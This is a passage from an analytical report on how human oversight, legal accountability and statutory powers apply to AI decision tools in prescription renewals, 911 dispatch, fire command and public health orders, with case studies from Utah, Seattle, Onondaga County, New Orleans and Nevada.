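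The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Human review shrinks in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
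3. After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

In phase one, the software is decision support with very thorough review. From phase two on, it makes the decision, and a doctor can discover a mistake only after the pharmacy has received the prescription.

The state also agreed not to discipline a clinician employed or contracted by Doctronic solely for being "the named prescriber", provided that the clinician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A renewal could therefore carry a doctor's name even though the licensing authority has promised not to hold the doctor accountable for it. But a physician who reviews a renewal is more than the named prescriber, so careless review might still lead to discipline. The agreement also leaves injured patients' legal remedies intact, but Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, criticised the contract as unclear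 on Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget. Undated slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* list changes to the terms and conditions "to clarify liability".

Utah could waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Software that authorises a drug without a clinician would be very hard to fit under section 520(o)(1)(E), which protects only software that makes recommendations to professionals. The later phases would therefore depend on the FDA choosing not to intervene.

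On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the programme immediately and complained that nobody had consulted the board. Eleven of its fourteen members signed the request. The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This was a good answer about phase one, but the board was also worried about what would follow it. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety.

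Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one after about seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The first 12-month term was due to end in late October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. An earlier status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded neither serious safety incidents nor robust evidence of benefits after three months.

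The results from the first five months look encouraging, with some reservations. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they did not approve a renewal, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. However, the second physician saw only the disagreements, so this procedure could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Nobody rechecked renewals that the first physician might have approved too easily. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

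Suppose these rates held for 1,000 requests, and that the 97% refers to renewals the AI recommended. The AI would recommend 720 renewals, about 22 of which neither physician would approve as they stood. These are not necessarily errors, since the physicians may only have wanted a recent blood test. In phase one, a physician would stop each of them before it reached the pharmacy, while in phase three, reviewers sampling 5 to 10% at random would see one or two. The AI also referred 28% of cases to physicians, who thought it had been overly cautious in 31% of those. Doctronic can tune it to approve more, which would be more convenient but might also increase the number of doubtful renewals.

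Fierce Healthcare later reported that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two, whereas the signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients. The agreement governs unless the state has amended it in writing. Utah's slides also include a longer-term model in which an AI system would go through FDA-evaluated training and a state-monitored "digital residency", and the licensing division would continue to enforce the rules. The state could then suspend the AI system itself, but a company would still need to pay for any harm.

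### Does "the clinician remains responsible" settle the matter?

Regulators, vendors and doctors' organisations often fall back on this phrase, and it has some merit. It gives the patient a person to question, discourages doctors from accepting advice carelessly, and stops hospitals from presenting a bad decision as a computer error.

But the phrase is about who answers for a decision, and it can be true almost regardless of who made the decision. It would be equally true of the ward doctor who rechecked the pulse and of a colleague who accepted the alert without looking up. It isn't enough for the insurer's physician in California, because the statute requires that physician to consider the case, and accepting responsibility for 120 unread denials would not meet that requirement. In Utah's later phases it would be partly false, because the state has agreed not to discipline a clinician merely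 for being named on the prescription.

The resuscitation room is the hardest case. The FDA regulates tools for urgent decisions because it thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to check them. If that is correct, a hospital cannot reasonably rely on the clinician alone to catch the tool's mistakes. It is fair to expect a doctor with forty seconds to notice that a patient does not look septic, and to stop the fluids if his breathing gets worse, but not to work out that a score of 82 came from a five-hour-old lactate result. Only the manufacturer and the hospital had time to prevent that mistake. The manufacturer could have displayed the age of the result, and the hospital's safety officer could have insisted on it before anyone switched the alert on. Malpractice law may still divide liability differently.

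## Emergency calls and ambulance dispatch

A dispatcher has about as little time as the doctor in the resuscitation room and can't see the patient. Long before machine learning, ambulance services dealt with this by giving dispatchers a script in which doctors had already made the hard choices. Dispatchers had given up much of their discretion before AI tools arrived, so it is fair to compare such a tool with the script, not with a dispatcher who decides freely.

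### How a call becomes an ambulance

Services differ in the details, but a medical call usually goes through six steps.

1. A call-taker establishes where the caller is and whether they need police, fire or medical help. In many American cities the call-taker then transfers medical calls to the fire department.
2. A dispatcher asks what has happened and picks the matching protocol, such as the one for chest pain.
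3. The dispatcher reads out that protocol's questions, for instance whether the patient is awake and breathing normally.
4. The answers produce a code for the type and urgency of the problem.
5. Software compares the code and the location with the available crews and recommends which to send.
6. The dispatcher sends a crew or refers the caller elsewhere, and gives first aid instructions if the patient needs them.

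The best-known script is the Medical Priority Dispatch System, which Jeff Clawson, a doctor in Salt Lake City, began developing in the late 1970s. It produces codes such as 10-D-1. The 10 stands for the chest pain card, the D for the second-highest of six urgency levels, and the 1 for the answer that determined the level, here that the patient is not fully alert. A local medical director decides beforehand which response to send for each code, so the same code can mean two crews in one city and one in another.

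The dispatcher still chooses the protocol card, judges whether "he's a bit out of it" means not alert, and notices when a caller's answers don't match how they sound. Many services let dispatchers use their own judgement to raise the urgency of a call but not to lower it, because sending an ambulance unnecessarily is less harmful than missing a heart attack.

Dispatchers also worked with software recommendations before AI was added. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022), a report from Seattle's city auditor, describes a dispatch system that uses the caller's reported problem and location to recommend which type of unit to send.

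A prompt from a trained model differs from a written protocol mainly because nobody can read the rule behind it. Suppose a written protocol refers callers with earache to a nurse. A doctor who thinks this is unsafe for diabetics can point to the line and ask for a change. A model trained on thousands of old calls has no such line, and although the doctor could test it on recorded calls from diabetics, they would first have to think of doing so. The model may also use features that no protocol card lists, and a new version can behave differently while the written protocol stays the same. However, the model can analyse every call from start to finish, including details that a tired dispatcher misses.

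### Seattle's nurse line

In 2022 the Seattle Fire Department began transferring some medical callers to a nurse line in Texas. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the line. Its nurses can give advice, arrange virtual care, send an Uber to take the patient to a clinic, or order an ambulance. The department and AMR expected the transfers to relieve busy ambulances and crowded emergency rooms.

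The department changed AMR's contract at the same time. AMR had generally faced penalties when its ambulances arrived late, but the new terms exempted any ambulance that a nurse orders, and the city stopped tracking how long those patients wait. Beekman reports in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that Lisa Herbold, who then chaired the council's public safety committee, supported the nurse line without knowing about this change or that most transferred callers would still go to hospital by ambulance. For many callers, then, a transfer affects when the ambulance comes and whether the city records the wait.

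Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 in April 2022 and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after being transferred to the nurse line. She died without receiving care, according to her estate, which sued the city and AMR. The department introduced the AI prompts about twenty months later, so they played no part in her case. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a compliance blog, warns against linking her death to the software. Her case is still relevant because the contract terms that permitted her wait also apply to callers whom dispatchers now transfer when the software suggests it.

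Nurse lines in other cities have better safeguards. Some cities kept response-time standards for ambulances that nurses order, and some automatically upgrade a response that is running late.

### Prompts on live calls

The software comes from Corti, a Danish company whose early product detected cardiac arrest from the sound of a call. Beekman (2026) traced the city's dealings with the company in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, an investigation for the *Seattle Times*. In 2019 the fire department signed an agreement that gave Corti access to 911 calls for training its model. Around the same time, the department rebuilt its call-taking process with custom Corti software and used the company's AI to check completed calls, only a small percentage of which staff could review.

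In December 2023 the department introduced prompts during live calls. The software now analyses every 911 medical call and displays a message when it rates a call suitable for the nurse line. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the council that a message can depend on the caller's words, pace and tone. The city pays Corti about $260,000 a year.

In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. A department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32% in May 2026. The department had also wanted dispatchers to use the nurse line more consistently, since some transferred callers much more readily than others. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that their use of it had not become more consistent. He still thought the department had validated the system, and he wanted to extend it to more serious calls.

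The department argues that calls are rising and crews are limited, so an ambulance sent to someone with a minor problem is unavailable for someone else. Assistant Chief Chris Lombard said that "the dispatcher still has the ultimate authority" and that nobody penalises dispatchers who ignore a prompt. Corti's spokesperson said that trained dispatchers make every determination under the department's own protocols, and that the rise in transfers was consistent with those protocols. If that is right, the software mostly reminds dispatchers of a rule that an accountable doctor had already approved, and the callers it helped divert should have gone to the nurse line anyway.

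The lack of penalties for disagreeing with the software counts in the department's favour. The dispatcher in the invented call had to fill in a form to disagree, and nothing suggests that Seattle's dispatchers do. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates thought the lack of penalties was important because an incentive to agree could erode human decisions about care. Corti's software may still create a subtler incentive. It has also checked the quality of dispatchers' completed calls, so a dispatcher might reasonably wonder whether ignored prompts count against her, even if they don't.

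The critics mostly do not object in principle to using AI on emergency calls. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said it was unclear whether the tool was good or bad and that people needed to know much more. The department had no measurements to share on whether the tool helped patients. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the same university, argued that a person wrongly diverted from the 911 system "has a right to know how it happened". Nobody currently tells callers that software is involved, so such a person would have trouble learning even that.

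### A tool that skipped public review

Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires the council to approve certain technologies before a department uses them. The fire department decided that Corti's software was not covered, reportedly because it neither stores audio nor identifies callers. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, nobody outside the department tested that conclusion. The reason also seems narrow, because the 2019 agreement described access to 911 calls as critical for building the model. Jevan Hutson, who directs a technology law clinic at the University of Washington, could not see how the tool escaped review.

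The city applied its surveillance review process to the older dispatch software, which suggests what type of unit to send, and Garcia audited the software as a result. The newer tool went into use with no public review, although it can contribute to a caller not getting an immediate ambulance.

The omission seems stranger because the city did publish an assessment of a second Corti product, an app that transcribes conversations between medics and patients, in August 2026. Under the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), medics tell patients about the app before using it, leave it off if a patient objects, and check both the transcript and the details that a language model extracts from it. Patients can therefore refuse software that helps with record-keeping, but 911 callers do not know about software that may have delayed their ambulance. Asking callers for consent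 would work poorly because someone reporting a stroke has no time to consider it, but the city could have published an assessment before the software showed its first prompt.

In 2019, a City of Seattle technology officer warned the fire department that AI could be biased in life-or-death decisions, according to the Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a *Seattle Times* story from November. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but apparently little was done about them. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want the department to suspend the AI tool until a public evaluation is complete.

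Her concern about accents would apply if, for example, a caller had a strong accent and the model missed the word that made the call urgent and suggested the nurse line. A dispatcher who heard the word could ignore the prompt, but one who also struggled with the accent might take it as confirmation. The model and the dispatcher would then be likely to fail on the same call.

The council's public safety committee questioned the department in September 2026. Scoggins repeated that dispatchers make the decisions, but KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a gap in oversight. Committee chair Bob Kettle's priority was the untracked ambulances. In *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, Beekman quotes Scoggins explaining that these calls "are now out of our system". The city can restore tracking before AMR's current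 five-year contract expires only if AMR agrees.

Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI's effectiveness, but gave no details. No results appear to have been published by early December. The evaluation would add little if it counted only transfers. To follow patients, the researchers will need AMR's records, because the city stopped collecting the waiting times in 2022.

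### What the 32% shows about who decides

The increase suggests that the prompts affect dispatchers' decisions. If the number of medical calls had stayed level and nothing else had changed, about a quarter of the transfers (32 in every 132) would be ones that dispatchers would not have made before. But Scoggins described a rapidly rising call load, and if medical calls had grown by 10% over the period, the share of callers transferred would have risen by only 20% (1.32 ÷ 1.10 = 1.20). Dispatchers may also have become more comfortable with the nurse line, which was less than two years old when the prompts began.

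Even if the prompts caused the whole increase, that would not show that the software makes the decisions, because a reminder can change what people do without taking the choice away from them. Figures for how many prompts dispatchers received and how many they followed are missing. A 32% rise could occur if dispatchers accepted nearly every prompt, or if they rejected most of a very large number.

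The tool's failure to make dispatchers more consistent, which was one of its goals, is better evidence, and it favours the department. Suppose one dispatcher used to transfer 50 of every 1,000 medical callers and a colleague transferred 100. Calls reach them more or less at random, so if both now obeyed the software, their rates should become similar. If their rates instead rose to 66 and 132, total transfers would be up by 32%, but the second dispatcher would still transfer twice as many callers. Seattle's result looks more like the second case. The tool seems to have changed the total number of transfers while leaving individual dispatchers to apply their own standards, which is the best available sign that people still decide.

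A caller's chance of getting an immediate ambulance depends partly on which dispatcher answers, but this variation doesn't prove that dispatchers judge independently of the software. The service would also look inconsistent if one dispatcher accepted every prompt and another ignored them all. Nor does independent judgment guarantee accuracy, because dispatchers who disagree with the software and with each other can't all be right about the same kind of call.

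The 32% figure does not show whether the additional transfers were safe. The harm to a patient who needed an ambulance may be slight if the nurse sends one promptly, but may not be if it takes four hours to arrive. The city does not record which happened.

### The same tool under other laws

If it were used in the EU, Seattle's tool would almost certainly be high-risk under the AI Act. Corti's prompts help sort calls by severity by identifying less severe ones, much as the assistant in the European Commission's draft does by alerting call-takers to emergencies. Once the Act's duties apply, a city using the tool would have to tell people about it and explain a harmful transfer to a caller who asked, which is close to what Calo wants.

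Article 22 of the GDPR is a worse fit. Under the SCHUFA approach, a patient would have to show that dispatchers draw strongly on the prompts, and the dispatchers' persistent inconsistency suggests that many do not. The patient might do better by examining the record of the dispatcher who took the call. If that dispatcher had followed 300 prompts in a row without asking a further question, the service would have a weak defence in citing the average across all its dispatchers.

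If a federal institution ran the tool, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making would cover it without any such inquiry, and the institution would have to publish its impact assessment before introducing it. The Directive would not stop a Canadian city from introducing the same prompts without an assessment.

New York's requirements would do the least for callers, because the only one left that applies to a city fire department is the protection for public employees. The argument that dispatchers' duties have passed to software is weak if the software gives prompts they are free to ignore, and much stronger if it answers the calls.

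### The Onondaga County lawsuit

In October 2026 the Civil Service Employees Association sued on behalf of dispatchers in Onondaga County, which includes Syracuse, to stop the county from using AI to answer certain non-emergency calls (Moss, *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls*, 2026). The union argues that New York law prohibits transferring government employees' work to AI software (Police1, *N.Y. dispatcher union sues, alleging AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls*, 2026).

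The argument matches the employment protection that stayed in New York's LOADinG Act through repeated rewrites. The dispatchers could not have relied on that protection a year earlier, because it did not yet cover county staff.

Central Current's *Onondaga County begins using AI to translate, transcribe and summarize 911 calls* reports that the county's 911 centre is badly short of staff and that officials hope the technology will reduce burnout. The notes of a presentation to county legislators in Onondaga County's *6.17.25 PS Minutes* (2025) record that the technology "does not replace the job of the call taker" and helps staff find details they may have missed. That is a fair description of transcription and translation. It is much harder to apply to the triage system for non-emergency calls that the same presentation covered, because software that answers a call does work a call-taker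 would otherwise do.

The county could reply that it has not transferred any of its dispatchers' duties. They still answer emergency calls and presumably some non-emergency ones, so they have the same job as before with fewer interruptions. The county could add that the law should not force it to leave callers waiting for staff it cannot hire. The union would answer that the statute refers to duties and functions, not only to jobs, and that answering non-emergency calls was one of those duties. The union seems to have the better argument on the wording alone, but a judge might hesitate to read the law so broadly that a county could not automate any part of an employee's work.

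No court appears to have ruled by early December 2026. A decision for the union would affect other counties, including Oneida County, which began using a non-emergency system in March (Oneida County, 2026). Its supplier, Prepared, also supplies Onondaga. Unions elsewhere have resisted AI systems without such a statute. WCPO's *Hamilton County Emergency Communications Center's proposed AI system on hold* reports that dispatchers in Hamilton County, Ohio, sent a cease-and-desist letter objecting to "unilateral implementation" of an AI answering system, and that the county put its plans on hold.

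Whatever the court decides, the law gives callers no rights, so they benefit only if their interests match the dispatchers'. The union could settle in return for a promise of no job losses, and the software would keep answering the same calls in the same way. A caller who mistook a stroke for a minor problem and dialled the non-emergency number could not use this provision to demand to speak to a person.

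### Duplicate crash calls in New Orleans

The Orleans Parish Communication District in New Orleans uses a voice agent from the company Carbyne to handle some 911 calls without a person. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the agent answers only when someone has already reported a vehicle crash, the new caller is within roughly 200 metres of it, and no call-taker is free. The agent identifies itself as New Orleans 911 and asks whether the person is calling about that accident. Any answer except "yes" returns the caller to the queue for a human.

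The district estimates that when a crash produces 20 calls, the agent handles 15 to 18 of them. A person reporting a heart attack nearby may then reach a call-taker sooner. Unlike Corti's model, the system uses a short list of conditions, so a supervisor can look for cases in which they fail. For example, a driver who answers "yes" when asked whether this is the same accident may be the first to notice that someone is trapped in the back seat, but that question alone will not reveal it. A second question, about whether the caller is hurt or has seen anything new, would take a few seconds.

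Legal tests based on whether a person took part would treat New Orleans more severely than Seattle, because no human takes part when the New Orleans agent handles a call, while a dispatcher at least formally considers every Seattle transfer. Yet the stakes are higher in Seattle, where a caller may be the only person who knows that a patient is ill. Most New Orleans callers are reporting a crash that the district already knows about. New Orleans could still defend its agent under a rule like Article 22 by arguing that losing a duplicate report has no significant effect on the caller. That defence would work if the caller was a passing motorist, but not if the caller was a driver with someone trapped in the back seat.

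Like Seattle, the city was not open about its use of AI. The agent appears to have been in use since 2023, but officials confirmed it publicly only in August 2026, after a post about it went viral.

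## Fire command and evacuation

Once a fire crew reaches the scene, one officer there takes over most of the important decisions from the dispatch centre. Laws on automated decisions about individuals rarely apply to the software that officer uses, so it matters more who holds command and how the service expects that person to decide.

### Statutes on command

Under New South Wales's *Fire and Rescue NSW Act 1989*, the officer in charge at a fire controls the brigades and may take "such measures as the officer thinks proper" to save life and property. The officer may also demolish a wall that in the officer's opinion may be dangerous. Because these powers depend on what the officer thinks, a structural model can inform the officer's opinion but cannot replace it. The officer may delegate functions, even orally, but only to an officer or member of a fire brigade, so they cannot be delegated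 to a program.

Under Connecticut's similar law, the municipal fire chief, or a member serving as officer-in-charge, directs emergency activities at the scene (Justia, *Authority of fire officer during emergency*, 2019). That officer may also order people to leave any building or place near the fire for their own protection.

England once had such a rule. The *Fire Services Act 1947* gave the senior fire brigade officer present "sole charge and control" of firefighting. The *Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004* repealed it and instead lets any employee with the fire authority's written authorisation do whatever they reasonably believe necessary to put out a fire or protect life. The new provision names no officer in charge. A firefighter who breaks down a door because a screen showed heat behind it must still reasonably believe that doing so is necessary, though a reading from a reliable sensor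 could well support that belief.

### Command in service doctrine

In England, the role of single incident commander therefore comes mainly from service doctrine. An archived edition of *Incident command* (2023), by the National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC), explains that the Act's main duties fall on the fire authority, which must provide staff, equipment and training. The NFCC publishes the UK's national guidance for fire services.

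In Australian doctrine, the "incident controller" need not be the officer in charge under the statute. The legal blog Australian Emergency Law (2021) argues that a senior officer may let a junior colleague run a fire, because that can itself be a proper measure, but must supervise and step in if things go badly. Legal responsibility stays with the Commissioner and ultimately the state. After a fatal explosion at Rutherford in 1999, the work safety authority prosecuted the state, not any firefighter. The blog's earlier post *So who is in charge* (2013) adds that a chief officer does not transfer accountability by appointing a controller. Installing software can hardly transfer accountability if appointing a trained person does not.

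American emergency services use the incident command system, which Californian and federal agencies developed after disastrous wildfires in 1970. One incident commander sets the objectives and handles every function not delegated to the operations, planning, logistics or finance staff. When several agencies have jurisdiction, their commanders can set the objectives together. The planning staff forecast how the incident will develop, so they are the natural users of a fire-spread model. Federal preparedness grants depend on adopting the system, but a local fire chief's legal powers come from state and local law.

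| | Set by statute | Left to doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | The officer in charge controls operations and may authorise only brigade members | Who acts as incident controller |
| Connecticut | The chief or officer-in-charge directs the scene and may order people to leave | The command structure beneath that officer |
| England | The authority must provide for firefighting; authorised employees may act on reasonable belief | The single commander, the decision process and the decision log |

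Doctrine does not guarantee good command. Richio (2024) notes in *Exploring the Integration of AI Decision Support in the Philadelphia Fire Department* that US investigators still cite "lack of command and control" as a leading factor in firefighter deaths. This finding is probably the best reason to give commanders better information.

### Where software enters the decision

NFCC's *Decision-making* describes a process with four stages, during which the commander keeps checking whether the incident is developing as expected.

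| Stage | What the commander does | Where software could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Gathers information on the incident, the resources and the risks | Finding people in drone video; predicting fire spread, structural collapse or flashover (the near-simultaneous ignition of everything in a room) |
| Plan | Sets objectives and tactics | Suggesting tactics, crews or evacuation zones |
| Decision controls | Checks why the decision is needed, what should happen next, and whether the benefits justify the risks | Displaying these questions, or a forecast for each option |
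| Action | Gives orders and follows them up | Transmitting an order or sounding a signal |

Predictions at the situation stage can narrow the commander's choice of plan, though they may look harmless because they resemble facts. A forecast that a roof will fall in three minutes, for example, leaves few plans other than withdrawal. A service has most reason to keep software from answering the questions at the decision controls stage, because if one program both recommends withdrawal and rates its benefits as outweighing the risks, the commander no longer has an independent check.

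The process also allows for decisions that skip the plan. NFCC distinguishes analytical decisions, in which a commander compares options, from intuitive ones, which are fast and need no conscious thought. The psychologist Gary Klein, who interviewed American fire commanders in the 1980s, found that experienced commanders seldom compared options. They recognised the kind of fire and took the first action that seemed workable. NFCC accepts that a cue can take a commander straight from situation to action, but wants the commander to apply the decision controls as soon as possible afterwards.

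An alert is meant to be a cue for intuitive decisions, so it reaches commanders when they are least likely to deliberate. A commander who recognises a type of fire from its smoke also expects certain things to happen in the next minute, and will notice if they don't. A risk score comes with no such expectation, so the commander would have to switch to analytical thinking to check it, and there is rarely time for that. NFCC lists acting on a single cue without the overall picture among its "decision traps". But it also warns that stress impairs intuition, so a fair trial would compare the software with a stressed commander's unaided judgement.

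### Tools in use and tools in development

British control rooms already routinely use mobilising systems that propose which resources to send to each type of incident, based on a response the service chose in advance. Under NFCC's *Decision-making* guidance for these rooms, staff should change the response when the information calls for it. They must log who decided, why, and which other options they rejected. The fire control commander may delegate tasks but remains the responsible person, according to NFCC's *Fire control command roles and responsibilities*.

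Nevada and other states use AI to identify and suppress wildfires (The Nevada Independent, 2025). US federal agencies have long used the Wildland Fire Decision Support System, which can simulate a fire under many possible weather sequences and map the chance of it reaching each area. The responsible land manager approves the response. Tools for predicting flashover or collapse inside a building seem less mature. In January 2024 Richio complained that many studies had tested their algorithms only in simulated environments, which cannot fully reproduce a real fire.

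The Rotterdam-Rijnmond safety region in the Netherlands was still developing its AI-based Decision Aid (AIDA) in May 2024. *Human Values for Responsible Decision-Support for Fire Services*, by Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx, reported early results from ten focus groups with 40 fire service staff, mostly commanders and dispatchers. One part of AIDA would find people in drone video and distinguish firefighters and ambulance crews from civilians. Another would use past incidents to predict what equipment a fire needs. A new "officer digital intelligence" would read the outputs and pass on what mattered.

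Participants thought this officer should support the commander and dispatcher but not make decisions. One scenario they discussed shows how hard that would be. Procedure calls for two vehicles at a burning building, but AIDA predicts that one is enough, and the digital officer agrees and tells the dispatcher. The dispatcher then has to disagree with both the prediction and the officer to keep the second vehicle.

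The researchers sorted the participants' concerns by human values, including autonomy, trust and accountability. On autonomy, staff feared losing the ability to work without the system. On trust, one participant worried that highlighting people on the screen would make users overlook everything else. On accountability, one said, "If I scale down and it is nevertheless serious, then it's my fault", while another expected the public to blame staff for not acting on information they had. A commander could therefore be blamed for following AIDA or for ignoring it. The researchers still planned to turn these concerns into design requirements, so their early results cannot show whether AIDA protects any of these values.

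Richio interviewed 12 members of the Philadelphia Fire Department and heard similar views. One called AI "just another tool" and insisted that the decision was still theirs to make. Most wanted more information, such as data on a building's stability, but over 60% also worried about depending on it too much. One pointed out that firefighters now get less experience because there are fewer fires. Commanders with less experience have more to gain from a collapse warning, but they are also less able to judge whether it is wrong.

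The study is better evidence of what officers want than of how they would behave. Richio belonged to the department and knew most of the participants. They were largely discussing tools they had not used, and the department was only starting to deploy Florian, an AI-enhanced system that tracks firefighters at a scene.

### Who may order people to leave

An incident commander can pull crews out of a building but may not have the power to evacuate the public. In Connecticut the fire officer-in-charge can order people to leave. In New South Wales a senior police officer can do so if "satisfied that there are reasonable grounds", under a provision quoted in Australian Emergency Law (2018). A fire officer there may remove people who might interfere with firefighting, and could probably use the general power to protect life to remove others. England's 2004 Act mentions restricting access to premises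 but not evacuation, although its power to do anything reasonably necessary may cover it. A tool that proposes evacuation zones should therefore send its proposals to whoever can order an evacuation locally, which may be the police.

A forecast can affect who is in command. In New South Wales, the Rural Fire Service's Commissioner must by law take charge of a bush fire if, in the Commissioner's opinion, it has grown or is likely to grow beyond local control (Australian Emergency Law, 2018). The Commissioner could reasonably use a spread model to form that opinion, but the model's output would not automatically remove the local commander.

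An alert threshold can amount to a decision, depending on what the official sees. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a wildfire will reach each of ten zones within two hours, and flags every zone above 30%. Three zones are above 30%, and another four are between 10% and 30%. If the police officer sees all ten estimates, she can still evacuate those four. If her map shows only the three flagged zones, whoever chose the 30% threshold, perhaps months before the fire started, has in practice decided that people in the other four can wait.

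If the software instead texts residents to leave as soon as their zone passes 30%, no official has considered the evacuation. In New South Wales, such a text would probably not be a valid police direction, because no officer was satisfied that there were grounds for one. Most residents would not know that, and they would be wise to leave anyway. An automatic warning can save lives when time is short, but a service should present it as a warning, not an order.

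### Nevada's law on final decisions

Nevada expressly reserves some emergency decisions for people. AB 325, which the governor approved on 30 May 2025, passed the state Assembly with no votes against (Open States, 2025). The final text (Nevada Legislature, *2025 Statutes of Nevada*, 2025) requires state and local emergency plans to include provisions ensuring that a natural person, not AI, makes "final decisions" on emergency response planning and on allocating resources in an emergency. A separate section bars public utilities from deciding to reduce or shut down service in an emergency "based solely on" AI.

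The law is narrower than it sounds. Its main rule governs what plans must contain, and it sets no penalty for an agency that ignores the rule. It also doesn't mention evacuation. Sending buses to a threatened town is clearly an allocation of resources, but ordering residents to leave is less clearly one. Nevada's emergency management law also generally uses "emergency" for events that the Governor determines need state help, so an ordinary house fire is probably not covered.

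AB 325 defines AI broadly enough to include systems that only make predictions or recommendations, but it restricts them only when they make the final decision. It doesn't specify how carefully a person must consider that decision, so an official who approves every deployment on a screen without reading it would arguably comply. The law would still stop an agency from planning to let software deploy crews with nobody involved, which may be all its sponsors wanted.

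### A collapse warning with 20 seconds to respond

Suppose an incident commander in Sydney has four firefighters searching a burning warehouse for a night watchman. Her screen displays "Roof collapse likely. Withdraw crews?" and she has 20 seconds to accept or reject. Reading the message takes about 3 seconds, and a radio call to the crew and their reply might take 12. She can ask one question, such as whether the roof is sagging, which leaves her 5 seconds to decide and no time to find out how the software reached its prediction.

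She may have important information that the software lacks. Suppose one such warning in ten precedes a real collapse, which would kill everyone inside. Leaving the crew in would cause an expected 0.4 firefighter deaths (0.1 × 4). If the watchman has a 30% chance of being alive and within the crew's reach, continuing the search would save an expected 0.27 lives (0.9 × 0.3), so she should withdraw. If someone has just seen him at a window near the crew, that chance might be 90%, and continuing would save an expected 0.81 lives, more than the 0.4 lost. NFCC's third decision control requires the same comparison by judgement, although nobody does this sum at a fire and a service may refuse to weigh lives this way. The message on her screen gives neither the chance of collapse nor any sign that a person is trapped.

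If an incident commander considers the AI's warning and then withdraws the crew, the decision is in practice hers. The log will look the same if she presses "accept" only because the box appeared. Under the majority's test in Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation, she has probably made a decision in both cases.

The service also has to decide what happens if she doesn't respond. If the warning stays on the screen, the software remains decision support. If the software sounds the evacuation signal after 20 seconds, it acts unless someone stops it. There is a good safety argument for the automatic signal, because she may be busy on another radio channel while the roof weakens. She could defend it as a measure she "thinks proper" if she had switched it on for this fire and knew what would trigger it. That defence would be much weaker if the service had left it on by default and she had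 never thought about it.

Sending the alarm straight to the firefighters would save more time but could undermine her command. One of the Philadelphia participants imagined AI in firefighters' packs warning them of dangers they had not sensed. A firefighter in the warehouse might then receive a warning that the commander had already rejected. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry asked NFCC to consider when firefighters should be discouraged from departing from instructions on their own initiative. NFCC responded in April 2026 with new guidance, announced in *Ineffective decision-making by non-command personnel* (2026). A service that buys such alarms should decide before any fire whether crews follow the alarm or the commander's order when the two conflict.

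Afterwards, the software can show when it gave the warning and which button she pressed, but not her reasons. NFCC's guidance calls for a record of the reasons for critical decisions, including decisions to take no action. If she kept the crew inside because a colleague had seen the watchman, she needs to log that as soon as she can, because otherwise an investigator would see only that she rejected a warning and the roof fell.

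## Public health orders and programmes

Public health officials usually have longer to decide than fire commanders, so they can write down their reasons before they act, and a court can reasonably ask to see them. Most of their powers, like those of a fire officer in New South Wales, depend on what the official believes. The official must conclude that isolating a person, closing premises or restricting a whole area is necessary before doing so.

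### What each official must believe

The Victorian and New Zealand wording below appears in the Supreme Court of Victoria's *Loielo v Giles* (2020), a case about Melbourne's pandemic curfew.

| Law | Who decides | What that person must believe or find |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria's emergency powers, as used in 2020 | An authorised officer | For a general direction, that it is reasonably necessary to protect public health |
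| Ontario's Health Protection and Promotion Act | A medical officer of health | On reasonable and probable grounds, that a communicable disease exists or may exist, that it puts people's health at risk, and that the order is necessary to reduce the risk |
| New Zealand's Health Act 1956 | A medical officer of health, with a minister's authorisation or during a declared emergency or epidemic | What isolation or quarantine they "think fit" to prevent an infectious disease from spreading |
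| California's Health and Safety Code | A local health officer | That there is reason to believe a contagious disease exists, or recently existed, in the area |
| England's Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, for orders on one person | A magistrate, on a local authority's application | That the person is or may be infected, the infection could cause significant harm, the person might infect others, and the order is necessary to reduce that risk |

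England's approach is the least open to automation. A local authority there can use a risk score only as evidence before a magistrate, who can ask how reliable it is. In Ontario, the medical officer can order isolation or close premises without going to court first, but the order has no effect unless it sets out reasons. Stating that a system flagged someone might explain why the officer suspected an infection, but not why isolation was necessary.

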